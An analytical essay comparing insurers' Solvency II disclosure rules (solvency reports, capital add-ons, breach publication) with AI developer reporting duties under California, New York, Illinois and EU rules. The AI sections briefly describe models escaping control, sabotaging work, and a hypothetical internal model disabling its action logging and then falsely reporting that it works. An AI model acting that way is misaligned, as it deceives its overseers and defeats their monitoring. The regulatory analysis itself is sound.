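Rohatsch's own study casts more doubt on the reports' usefulness. She tracked share prices from twenty trading days before to twenty trading days after the publication of each SFCR from 2017 to 2021. Abnormal returns after publication were positive in 2017, 2019 and 2020 and negative in 2018 and 2021, and they roughly cancelled out over the five years. In 2017 investors reacted positively whether an insurer's solvency ratio was high or low. Gatzert and Heidinger, however, found a loss for weak insurers that year, and Rohatsch attributes the difference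 to the two studies' samples.

Significant price reactions to SFCRs often came three or four weeks after publication, by which time other news could have moved the shares. When insurers published quarterly or half-yearly results that beat expectations, prices usually responded within a day, with an average abnormal gain of about 0.6% on the day of publication. Changes in credit ratings also moved prices more than SFCRs did. Rohatsch concludes that there is at least weak market discipline, and that simpler reports might strengthen it.

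Investors seem to care about an insurer's solvency ratio, but it is much less clear that they learn anything new from the full report. All three studies also cover only listed insurers, so they leave out mutuals such as Equitable Life, which have no share price.

### Tables alone, or a clearer account?

GDV wants insurers to publish much less text. Policyholders would get clearly published solvency ratios instead of their own part of the report. Professionals would get only the SFCR's quantitative templates, which already contain more than 1,300 data points. GDV believes these readers mainly want figures they can compare and process by computer. It wants the EU to consider this change within three years of the new two-part SFCR taking effect.

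BETTER FINANCE and BdV want each report to open with a plain-language summary, with a standard set of indicators that readers could compare across the EU. They would also add some narrative, for instance on how inflation affects a policy's value. They want all the reports to be free to download from one database, with the tables in a spreadsheet format.

Both sides want standard figures that people can compare, and they disagree mainly about the text of the reports. The Central Bank of Ireland already publishes named insurers' tables in consolidated form, and a respondent to EIOPA's consultation said that users had received this well. Gatzert and Heidinger also suggest a central platform and further standardisation.

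The evidence on investors leans towards GDV's position. Share prices responded more to key figures than to the written sections, and GDV's plan would keep the table that shows the effect of the adjustments. But the written sections were the generic prose that EIOPA had complained about, so we can't tell from this how investors would respond to a specific account of an insurer's risks.

A solvency ratio alone could mislead policyholders. After the first round of SFCRs, Frank Grund, then head of insurance supervision at BaFin, warned that an insurer with a ratio of 120% might have a more stable business than one with a higher ratio. The insurer with the higher ratio might be in a more volatile line of business, use transitional measures or measure its risks differently. Grund thought nobody could make sense of the ratios without knowing about such differences. He was still satisfied with the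 first reports, apart from a few shortcomings. BaFin was still defending SFCRs in July 2024, a few months after GDV's press briefing, according to the headline of Tauber (2024), *BaFin verteidigt SFCR-Berichte*.

For the home insurer that depended on one reinsurer, the only public clue to its weakness was a sentence in the narrative about its storm protection. GDV's proposal would remove that sentence along with the handbook text about governance.

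Policyholders might well act on a plain statement of the risk that their insurer will default. Rohatsch cites experiments by Zimmer and colleagues in which even a tiny increase in that risk sharply reduced what people were willing to pay for cover, as long as they had a risk-free alternative. She also notes that this pressure has limits. A pedestrian injured by a driver did not choose the driver's insurer, and a driver with few assets who must buy cover by law may take the cheapest policy.

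The consumer groups' case would be stronger with evidence that people read summaries. CEIOPS advised in 2009 that each report open with a short summary for policyholders, but this did little to increase readership in Germany. A better summary may help, but probably only if insurers or comparison websites show it to people when they are choosing a policy. One of the more practical ideas in EIOPA's consultation was to link the policyholders' section to the other documents that customers receive.

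### Can a report that few people read still discipline its author?

Having to publish a report may change an insurer's behaviour before anyone reads it. Dong (2014), in *The Impact of Firm-Level Transparency on the Ex Ante Risk Decisions*, describes how this could work. Disclosing large risks can hurt an insurer's share price and put off customers, so an insurer that worries about these reactions has a reason to take less risk.

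Nine downloads a month give an insurer less reason to expect a reaction to its report, but a single reader can be enough to cause one. BETTER FINANCE needed only one copy of each report to tell policyholders in five countries which companies had become more opaque. A rival's sales team could likewise tell policyholders about an insurer's poor solvency ratio.

Download counts don't include the people who read a report while preparing it. The insurer's staff collect the figures and draft the text, and the board has to approve it. According to one reply to EIOPA's consultation, auditors in countries that required an audit often read the whole report and asked for changes even to parts outside their remit. According to another, audits reassured the boards of small insurers, and in the UK this made up for at least part of the cost. Such scrutiny can improve both the report and the company's understanding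 of its risks before publication.

But most of that benefit does not depend on publication. The board must also approve the RSR and the ORSA supervisory report, which go only to the supervisor. If signing a document makes directors careful, they should be careful with these too, perhaps more so, because they know an expert will read them.

Publication lets outsiders quote the report later. Suppose the home insurer's directors approve an SFCR which states that the company does not rely heavily on any one reinsurer. If Reinsurer A then collapses, journalists and policyholders' lawyers can quote that sentence to them. The directors cannot know in advance which sentence will matter, so they have some reason to check them all. This works only if old reports remain available. EIOPA proposed in 2019 that insurers keep each report on their websites for five years.

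The easiest way for a company to avoid an embarrassing quotation is to write only generic text, such as paragraphs copied from a governance handbook. It might do this because it expects no one to read the report or because it fears that the wrong people will. Signing a report does not guarantee that it is complete either, as Equitable Life's accounts showed. Public reporting is likely to impose more discipline on figures in a standard table, where an insurer must enter a number and an auditor can check some of them, than on a description of risks that the company words for itself.

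The share-price studies cannot show how strong this effect is. If an insurer raised capital in November to avoid reporting a weak ratio in April, investors would have no bad news to react to, and an event study would find no price reaction. European insurers strengthened their capital before and after Solvency II took effect, as Rohatsch notes, but the new rules often raised their capital requirements at the same time. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare insurers that faced the same capital rules but differed in what they had to publish.

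## What happens when an insurer must publish bad news?

Solvency II requires insurers to publish two facts that few managers would volunteer: that the supervisor has imposed a capital add-on, and that the company's own funds fell below its SCR or MCR. But an insurer with a credible plan to fix such a shortfall may wait months to disclose it while it raises the money.

### What the annual report must admit

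The rules for the SFCR are in Article 51 of the directive, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook as *Report on solvency and financial condition*. An insurer that breached its MCR during the year, or significantly breached its SCR, must disclose the amount, cause and consequences of the breach and what it did in response, even if it has since repaired the breach. The supervisor cannot exempt the insurer from this disclosure on grounds of competition.

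Article 51(2) requires an insurer with a calculated SCR of €100 million and an add-on of €25 million to show the two amounts separately and concisely explain the supervisor's reasons for the add-on. If the insurer published only the total of €125 million, a reader might think it had simply taken on more risk.

Article 51 does not put a number on "significant", so it is unclear whether an insurer with 90% of its SCR has to report the shortfall. An insurer must report a breach that it has already repaired, but the article does not explicitly require the same for an add-on that the supervisor has already removed. According to EIOPA's *Report on the Use of Capital Add-Ons During 2017* (2018), two supervisors imposed their first add-ons in 2017, both for poor governance, and removed them before the year ended. Such brief add-ons might never appear in an annual report.

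### When the news cannot wait for the annual report

Article 54 requires an insurer to publish, between annual reports, any major development that significantly affects the relevance of its last SFCR. For breaches of the capital requirements, the article sets time limits that run from the day the breach is observed. EIOPA reproduces the article on a companion page, also called *Report on solvency and financial condition*.

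| Situation | Breach of the MCR | Significant breach of the SCR |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor thinks the insurer cannot produce a realistic repair plan | Publish at once | No equivalent rule |
| The supervisor has not received a realistic plan | Publish after one month | Publish after two months |
| The supervisor thought the plan realistic, but the breach continues | Publish after three months | Publish after six months |
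| The insurer repairs the breach in time | Wait for the annual report | Wait for the annual report |

The insurer must publish the size of the shortfall, its origin and consequences, and any measures taken so far. If a plan has failed to repair the breach within three or six months, the insurer must also say what it will try next. Article 302 of the European Commission's regulation also requires the insurer to publish an updated SFCR, according to EIOPA's text of the article.

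If the storm arrives and Reinsurer A collapses, the home insurer that relied on it might find on 10 January 2028 that it has own funds of €20 million, €15 million short of its €35 million MCR. If the supervisor sees no realistic way to make up the shortfall, the insurer must publish the shortfall at once. Otherwise it has until 10 February to produce a plan and, if the supervisor finds the plan realistic, until 10 April to make it work.

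Suppose the insurer's parent company pays in €80 million on 1 April. Own funds rise to €100 million, enough to meet both requirements. None of the time limits has run out, so the insurer can wait to disclose the breach until its SFCR for 2028, which is due by 6 May 2029. A family that bought a policy in February 2028 might find out roughly 15 months later that its insurer's own funds had been below the level at which it could lose its licence.

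The time limits are only a minimum, and a storm that destroys most of an insurer's own funds might well count as a major development by itself. But someone has to make that judgement, and an insurer negotiating its own rescue has a strong incentive to decide that it can delay publication.

The delay gives the insurer time to find money before customers and lenders react. It also makes any announcement more alarming. If insurers had to publish every breach immediately, some announcements would concern small problems they were about to fix. Under Article 54, an early announcement usually means that the supervisor has not seen a believable plan or that the plan has failed. A similar choice arises over how soon an AI developer should report a safety incident it has not yet fixed.

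The European Parliament and Council left Article 54 unchanged when they amended the directive, and they kept the duties to publish breaches and add-ons in the new version of Article 51. They wrote in the preamble that insurance failures since Solvency II began showed the need for more consistent supervision across the EU, but they did not conclude that the public should hear about breaches sooner.

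### The years when insurers could hide an add-on

The original Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) allowed a country to let its insurers publish their total SCR without showing how much of it was an add-on, until 31 October 2017 at the latest. Solvency II started in January 2016, more than three years later than planned, and the legislators extended this grace period to 31 December 2020.

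Under the option, investors could see the lower solvency ratio without learning that it resulted from the supervisor finding fault with the original calculation.

Twenty-two countries took up the option to let insurers hide their capital add-ons, according to EIOPA (2017). The UK was one of them, but its supervisor's rules, in the PRA Rulebook's *Report on Financial and Solvency Conditions*, allowed this only for an insurer's first two financial years under Solvency II. Most of the other countries kept the option until December 2020. Two insurers in one country still published their add-ons in 2017 and explained the reasons for them, which EIOPA welcomed as a way to demystify add-ons.

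EIOPA's first count of capital add-ons included some that the public could not see, because the option restricted what insurers published but did not affect what supervisors told EIOPA. Of the 20 add-ons in the count, 15 were from Britain, which had used the option. The law firm William Fry was therefore wrong to say, in *EIOPA Publishes First Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons* (2018), that the count covered only the nine countries that had not used it.

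Nakamura (中村, 2021), in *EIOPAによる資本アドオンの使用に関する2020年報告書の公表*, a Japanese summary of EIOPA's findings, reports that seven of the nine insurers with a capital add-on at the end of 2020 disclosed it in their SFCR. Most insurers did not have to do so until their reports on 2021. One of the other two left the add-on out. The other was in liquidation and published no SFCR, so its policyholders had no current report when they had most reason to want one.

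### How many add-ons there are

EIOPA counts add-ons at the end of each year. The table covers add-ons for individual insurers and leaves out the few that supervisors imposed on whole insurance groups.

| Country | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | Not included |
| France | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ireland | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
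| Italy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 9 |

The figures for 2018 come from EIOPA's *Report on the Use of Capital Add-Ons During 2018* (2019), and Nakamura gives the breakdown for 2019 and 2020. The other countries are Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Spain. The total halved in 2020 mainly because EIOPA no longer counted the UK. Excluding British insurers from both years, it fell only from ten to nine.

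Add-ons are therefore very rare. In 2018, 21 of 2,819 insurers had one. But they make a large difference to those insurers. Among standard-formula insurers with add-ons, the add-ons made up 30% of the total SCR in 2017, 32% in 2018, 38% in 2019 (EIOPA, 2021) and 25% in 2020 (according to a second EIOPA notice from 2021). For individual insurers, the share in 2020 ranged from 1% to 86%.

The largest add-ons may reflect unusual risks rather than bad management. The Norwegian Shipowners' Mutual War Risks Insurance Association had an SCR of $386 million in 2020, of which $270 million was an add-on. The standard formula cannot model war, piracy and terrorism, so almost any supervisor would have to correct it for a company that insures ships against them. In 2018, too, specialist insurers covering risks such as war and liability for medicines had the highest add-ons in percentage terms.

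Add-ons for poor governance reflect much worse on the managers, and supervisors had imposed only two at the end of 2018. The published justification matters because without it, a reader could not tell a well-run insurer of ships in war zones from a company that has lost control of its spending.

### Does publicity put supervisors off?

A supervisor who expects an add-on to frighten customers might decide not to impose it. EIOPA similarly suggested in its report on 2017 that the "negative image" of add-ons might inhibit supervisors. It also offered other explanations, including the amount of judgement an add-on requires and the repeated warnings that it is a last resort.

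A year later EIOPA reported the reasons some supervisors gave. Besides the last-resort rule, they cited the huge amount of data they needed to justify an add-on and the risk of a long court case. Some thought they should have imposed add-ons in certain cases but had not because the process was too complex. They did not cite publicity. Supervisors might be reluctant to admit fearing bad headlines, but the obstacles they described seem enough to explain much of the result.

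The grace period offers a better test. Supervisors hardly used add-ons then, even though most countries allowed insurers to hide them. If publicity were the main deterrent, supervisors would probably have used add-ons freely. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because add-ons tend to last. In 18 of the 23 cases in 2017, the insurer had already had one the year before. A supervisor imposing an add-on in 2018 could therefore have expected it to still be in place, and public, in 2021.

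The UK allows a rough comparison, because British insurers lost the right to keep their add-ons confidential after the 2017 financial year. The number there fell from 14 in 2017 to 9 in 2019, while the total in all the other countries rose from 9 to 10. Publication may have deterred the supervisor from imposing add-ons, or insurers may have fixed their problems to avoid having to publish them, which is the effect EIOPA hoped for. But the British number had already begun to fall before the change, and with so few cases, a handful of unrelated decisions could explain the whole difference.

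The evidence that supervisors settle matters informally is clearer. EIOPA found five "self-imposed" add-ons in 2017 and three in 2018. EIOPA believed that in some of these cases the supervisor should have considered a formal add-on, but the company had agreed to hold extra capital instead. Two Dutch insurance groups had formal add-ons in 2017 that became self-imposed the following year.

An informal agreement of this kind can mislead the public. Suppose an insurer has own funds of €150 million, an SCR of €100 million and a private understanding that it will hold another €25 million. It can publish a solvency ratio of 150%, but with a formal add-on the ratio would be 120%. If its own funds then fall to €110 million, a formal add-on would put it in breach, with a ratio of 88%. Under the informal agreement, it has broken no capital requirement and has nothing to announce. EIOPA objected to such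 agreements partly because only a formal add-on changes the SCR and triggers the rules on disclosure and breaches.

Some supervisors had argued that they needed few add-ons because insurers held plenty of capital. EIOPA disagreed. If a supervisor leaves an SCR uncorrected because the company can easily meet it, the published ratio does not fairly represent the company's position. This matters more to outside readers than to the supervisor, who already knows the SCR is too low.

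Fear of publicity may have prevented a few add-ons, but the evidence that it did is weak. The legal and practical burden of imposing one is a better-documented explanation. Readership may also matter, because so few people downloaded German insurers' SFCRs that an add-on in the capital section was unlikely to alarm many of their policyholders unless a journalist or a competitor pointed it out.

### Can an announcement cause the failure it warns of?

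The best argument for delaying bad news concerns life insurers. Many of their customers have savings policies that they can surrender, or cash in early. If customers hear that the company is short of capital, those who leave first are likely to be paid in full, and those who wait may not be. Even a customer who believes the company is basically sound has a reason to leave if they expect others to leave.

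Suppose a life insurer has assets of €1,090 million and obligations of €1,000 million. Its own funds are €90 million and its SCR is €100 million, so it has breached the SCR but can still pay everyone. After it announces the breach, customers owed €500 million ask for their money. To pay them quickly, the insurer has to sell investments for 15% less than their recorded value. It therefore sells investments recorded at about €588 million and loses €88 million, so the withdrawals prompted by the announcement leave only €2 million of own funds to protect the customers who stayed.

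The danger depends on the type of policy. Savers have a reason to wait, because they may face a surrender charge or lose a valuable guarantee if they leave. A home insurer's customers have no savings to withdraw but can refuse to renew, so an announcement is more likely to cause a gradual loss of business than a sudden demand for cash. Supervisors still plan for many customers ending their policies at once. The 2024 stress test of European insurers combined such a "mass lapse" with falling markets and higher claims (EIOPA, 2024).

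But keeping the breach secret harms other people. While the insurer works on its repair plan, new customers may buy policies they would have refused had they known about the breach, and existing customers keep paying premiums. They lose nothing if the plan succeeds, but if it fails, they have put more money into a company that its managers and supervisor knew was in trouble. Delay may also favour the best-connected customers, who are more likely to hear rumours and leave early.

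The rules could allow an insurer to keep a capital shortfall private for months. FWU Life in Luxembourg reported its shortfall to its supervisor on 19 July 2024. Suppose the supervisor thought the company's plan to fix it was realistic. Article 54 would then have required publication by 19 October if the company still breached its minimum capital requirement (MCR), or by 19 January 2025 if it still breached only the higher solvency capital requirement (SCR). The company stopped collecting premiums on 23 January and was in liquidation by the end of the month. The Luxembourg supervisor's notice that the recovery plan had failed and EIOPA's notice to policyholders were both issued in 2025.

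A saver paying monthly could have made six more payments between the July warning and the January deadline. An earlier official warning would have let that saver stop paying, but it might also have led policyholders to cash in their policies while the company was still trying to raise capital. The outcome does not show whether silence or publicity would have been better, because nobody knows whether the plan could have worked under other conditions.

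A supervisor can also announce an insurer's problem and block withdrawals at the same time. In February 2023 the Italian supervisor, IVASS, stopped customers of the life insurer Eurovita from cashing in their policies. The suspension lasted until the end of October, by which time five large insurers had arranged to take over the policies. It prevented a run without keeping the trouble secret. However, people who needed their savings during those months could not withdraw them, and the suspension came too late for anyone who had bought a policy the month before.

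A supervisor could protect new customers by stopping the insurer from selling policies while it repairs its capital. This would not require announcing the size of the shortfall, although brokers would soon ask why the company had stopped selling. The ban would not help existing customers decide whether to keep paying their premiums.

The argument for delaying publication is therefore strongest for a short delay at a life insurer whose customers can withdraw large sums and whose rescue has a good chance of success. It is weak for most non-life insurers. Article 54 gives life and non-life insurers the same amount of time.

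### Publishing stress-test results

A stress test can produce bad news about an insurer that has not breached any requirement. Customers might take a poor result as a warning long before Article 54 applied. EIOPA's 2024 stress test was its sixth across the EU since 2011, according to the NLI Research Institute.

EIOPA has needed insurers' consent to publish their individual results because of the supervisor's duty of secrecy. Voluntary publication makes the industry look stronger than it is if the strongest companies are the most willing to agree. It may also arouse suspicion about the companies that don't publish, some of which may have refused for reasons unrelated to their results.

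The European Parliament and Council have added an exception for stress tests to Article 64, and it will remove this obstacle from 30 January 2027. The exception will also let supervisors send the outcome to EIOPA for publication with the EU-wide results. Its wording does not mention named companies, but supervisors could already publish totals and averages, so it would add little unless it covered individual results.

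The exception permits publication but doesn't require it, so a supervisor worried about surrenders can still keep a weak insurer's result private, though the insurer can still choose to publish it. If supervisors name only the companies that did well, readers will have the same difficulty they had when insurers could decide for themselves whether to publish.

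## What must AI developers publish, and what do they tell only a regulator?

California requires a large frontier AI developer to publish a summary of the severe risks of each new model it releases. If the company uses a model only internally, it reports the risks confidentially to a state office. New York and Illinois have copied most of this arrangement in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is closer to Solvency II, because a developer sends its full assessment to the regulator and publishes at most a summary.

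### What companies publish by choice

Developers published some of this information before any law required it. OpenAI has released system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, with most of its major models since GPT-4 in 2023. The cards include results from tests for severe risks, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind publishes model cards for much the same purpose and, for some models, a longer report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules for handling severe risks.

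Anthropic also publishes system cards, and in October 2025 it added a pilot risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that the overall risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and published its own opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

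The pilot report covered Anthropic's own use of its models as well as its customers' use. All the laws described below allow developers to keep their conclusions about internal use confidential, so Anthropic is like an insurer that chooses to publish its ORSA results.

A company can also delay a voluntary report or decide not to write one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to some users in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

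### Released models in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) made part of this practice compulsory from January 2026. Legislators noted in the bill that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

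- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

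The second is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may put all this in a system card. Under these rules, a large developer could no longer release a new frontier model and publish the card three weeks later.

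SB 53 does not prescribe tests or a standard format for the results. One company could report that its model failed to help novices make a weapon, while another reports only that its model scored below a threshold the company chose. Readers would struggle to tell which model was safer, just as readers of the SFCR struggled when insurers tested themselves against different falls in share prices.

SB 53 lets a developer remove sensitive passages from its transparency report before publishing it. The developer must keep those passages for five years, but the law does not require it to send them to the state or anyone else. California's officials may therefore know no more about a released model than someone who reads the company's website. An insurer, by contrast, must give its supervisor whatever it leaves out of its SFCR.

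### Internal models in California

Developers often use a model themselves before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. If the model can act on the company's computers for hours without supervision, it may be able to do harm before any customer uses it.

Large developers report these risks in confidential summaries, which they normally send every three months to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents.

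A company's published framework must still explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The public therefore learns about the process but not the results, much as an SFCR describes an insurer's ORSA without giving its conclusions.

However, Cal OES receives much less than an insurance supervisor does. An ORSA supervisory report sets out the methods and assumptions behind its conclusions, but SB 53 requires only "a summary" of the developer's assessment and does not list what the summary must contain. The law also lets the developer decide how often to assess internal use, though the developer must state this in its own framework and then follow it.

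Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally for five months and releases it in June. If the developer assesses the model in February and reports quarterly, Cal OES might receive a summary at the end of March. In June, the public would get a summary of the risk assessments for the released model. If the developer decided in May to keep the model for its own use, the public might never see any results, even if the developer held it back because it was too dangerous to release.

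### How the internal assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. After the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved the bill, legislators dropped this requirement and had developers send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

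The committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not identify who objected to publishing the internal assessments, or why.

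California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to government records, so the law states a reason for keeping the reports confidential. The legislators found that publishing them could endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident. CEIOPS argued for keeping ORSA results confidential because insurers would write more candidly in private, but the legislators did not make that argument about developers.

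Public safety is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a method for disabling a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold a company's overall conclusion that the risk from its internal models is low, or that it has risen since the last report. SB 53 already requires developers to publish summaries of results for released models, which more people can misuse than internal ones. Legislators may also have wanted to protect commercial secrets, since a report on an internal model could reveal to competitors what a company is about to release, but they did not give this as their reason.

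### Reporting safety incidents

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the Cal OES portal that developers use.

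SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), resulting in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

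SB 53 therefore doesn't require a company to report the theft of its best model's weights until someone has been hurt, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. This is partly because the amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

Deception by a model is harder to classify. If an internal model switches off the software that records its actions and then reports that the recording is working, its developer has to decide whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If so, the developer should report it to Cal OES within 15 days. If not, the episode might appear in the next quarterly summary, if the developer included it in an assessment and thought it important enough to mention.

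Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. An incident in February 2027 might not appear until the January 2028 report. SB 53 also bars Cal OES from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

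Anonymity may be hard to maintain because so few companies train frontier models. If only one incident occurred in a year, a useful description of it might identify the developer. Cal OES could avoid this by reporting little more than the number of incidents, but readers would learn almost nothing about what went wrong.

Insurers must eventually publish a breach of their Minimum Capital Requirement under their own names, whereas SB 53 never requires an AI developer to publish an incident, even after it has fixed the problem. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might still require an announcement, and the developer can choose to make one.

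Employees whose work involves managing the risk of such incidents can also report confidentially to California's attorney general if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The attorney general must not publish anything that identifies them, but will report anonymised information about their disclosures to the Legislature and the Governor each year from 2027. The state could therefore learn of a danger that managers left out of both their public and confidential reports.

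### New York's RAISE Act

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, before the final wording was available. She signed the amendment containing the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

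The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents and requires the same public documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. The wording differs slightly in that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. It is unclear whether companies will write longer frameworks as a result or use the same document in both states.

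In New York, developers send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. The summaries are due every three months or on another schedule the office has agreed to. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule as long as it tells Cal OES.

New York's office may share these summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. California's law allows officials to share incident reports and employees' disclosures but does not mention internal-use summaries. More officials might therefore read a summary sent to New York than one sent to California.

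The summaries are meant to be exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, since section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit them. A journalist seeking a summary might still ask a court to decide whether the exemption applies.

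New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. They can't extend the deadline by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion. The office's first anonymised report is due on 1 January 2028. It must include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could be more informative than California's report.

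New York can also more easily change which information is public and which is confidential. The law authorises the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about past incidents. The office could, for example, require companies to publish an account of each incident once they have fixed the cause, although a company might challenge such a rule.

Large developers must also register and name their main owners. The office will publish a list of registered companies (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Registration opened on 10 November 2026 (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

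Even with these rules, the public may not get a clear answer about the level of risk. When representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before New York's city council in October, none could say clearly how likely AI systems were to cause catastrophic harm, 張 reported. A company can also describe the tests it ran in a transparency report without saying how likely such harm is.

### Illinois adds a public audit

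The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also starts to apply on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework under it until 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers publish transparency reports but send summaries of internal-use risks confidentially to the state's emergency management agency. They have 72 hours to report incidents, and the agency's first anonymised public report is due in 2029.

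Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, a provision California's legislators had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework requirements. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit could help readers because someone outside the company will have checked whether the company kept its published promises. But a company could follow its framework and still underestimate a risk, so a good audit result would not mean its models were safe. The new audit of insurers' balance sheets has a similar limit.

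The developer sends the state the redacted audit report and keeps the complete version. Officials will see no more of the audit than the public does unless they obtain the rest in some other way.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, offers companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: loss of control of a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

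A company that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it releases the model in the EU. If it needs more time and is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must justify the company's decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes test results, reports from outside evaluators and random samples of the model's responses in tests, so that officials can interpret the results themselves.

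The AI Office receives something much closer to an ORSA supervisory report than California's officials do. Its officials can follow the company's argument and look for a weak step, whereas officials at Cal OES have only a summary.

The public is entitled to less than the regulator. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, companies publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the company's precautions in general terms. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

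The company makes the first judgment about whether publication is necessary, and the wording allows either answer. The company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary would not reduce the risk further. Outside researchers might reply that they can spot mistakes the AI Office has missed, so publication would help assess the risk.

The condition may make little practical difference to large American developers. If they release the same model in California and Europe, they have to publish a transparency report for California anyway, and Europeans can read it online. The condition could matter more for a European company too small to count as a large developer in California.

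Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it can do so in another way.

The Code also covers some incidents that SB 53 leaves out. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm, such as injury to someone's health. It does not have to publish these reports.

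However, the EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. A model that a developer uses only for its own research generally needs no Model Report, so Cal OES might receive a summary of the model's risks while the AI Office receives nothing.

### Could federal law replace the state rules?

Congress could override the state laws and decide what developers must publish. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. The order did not repeal those laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

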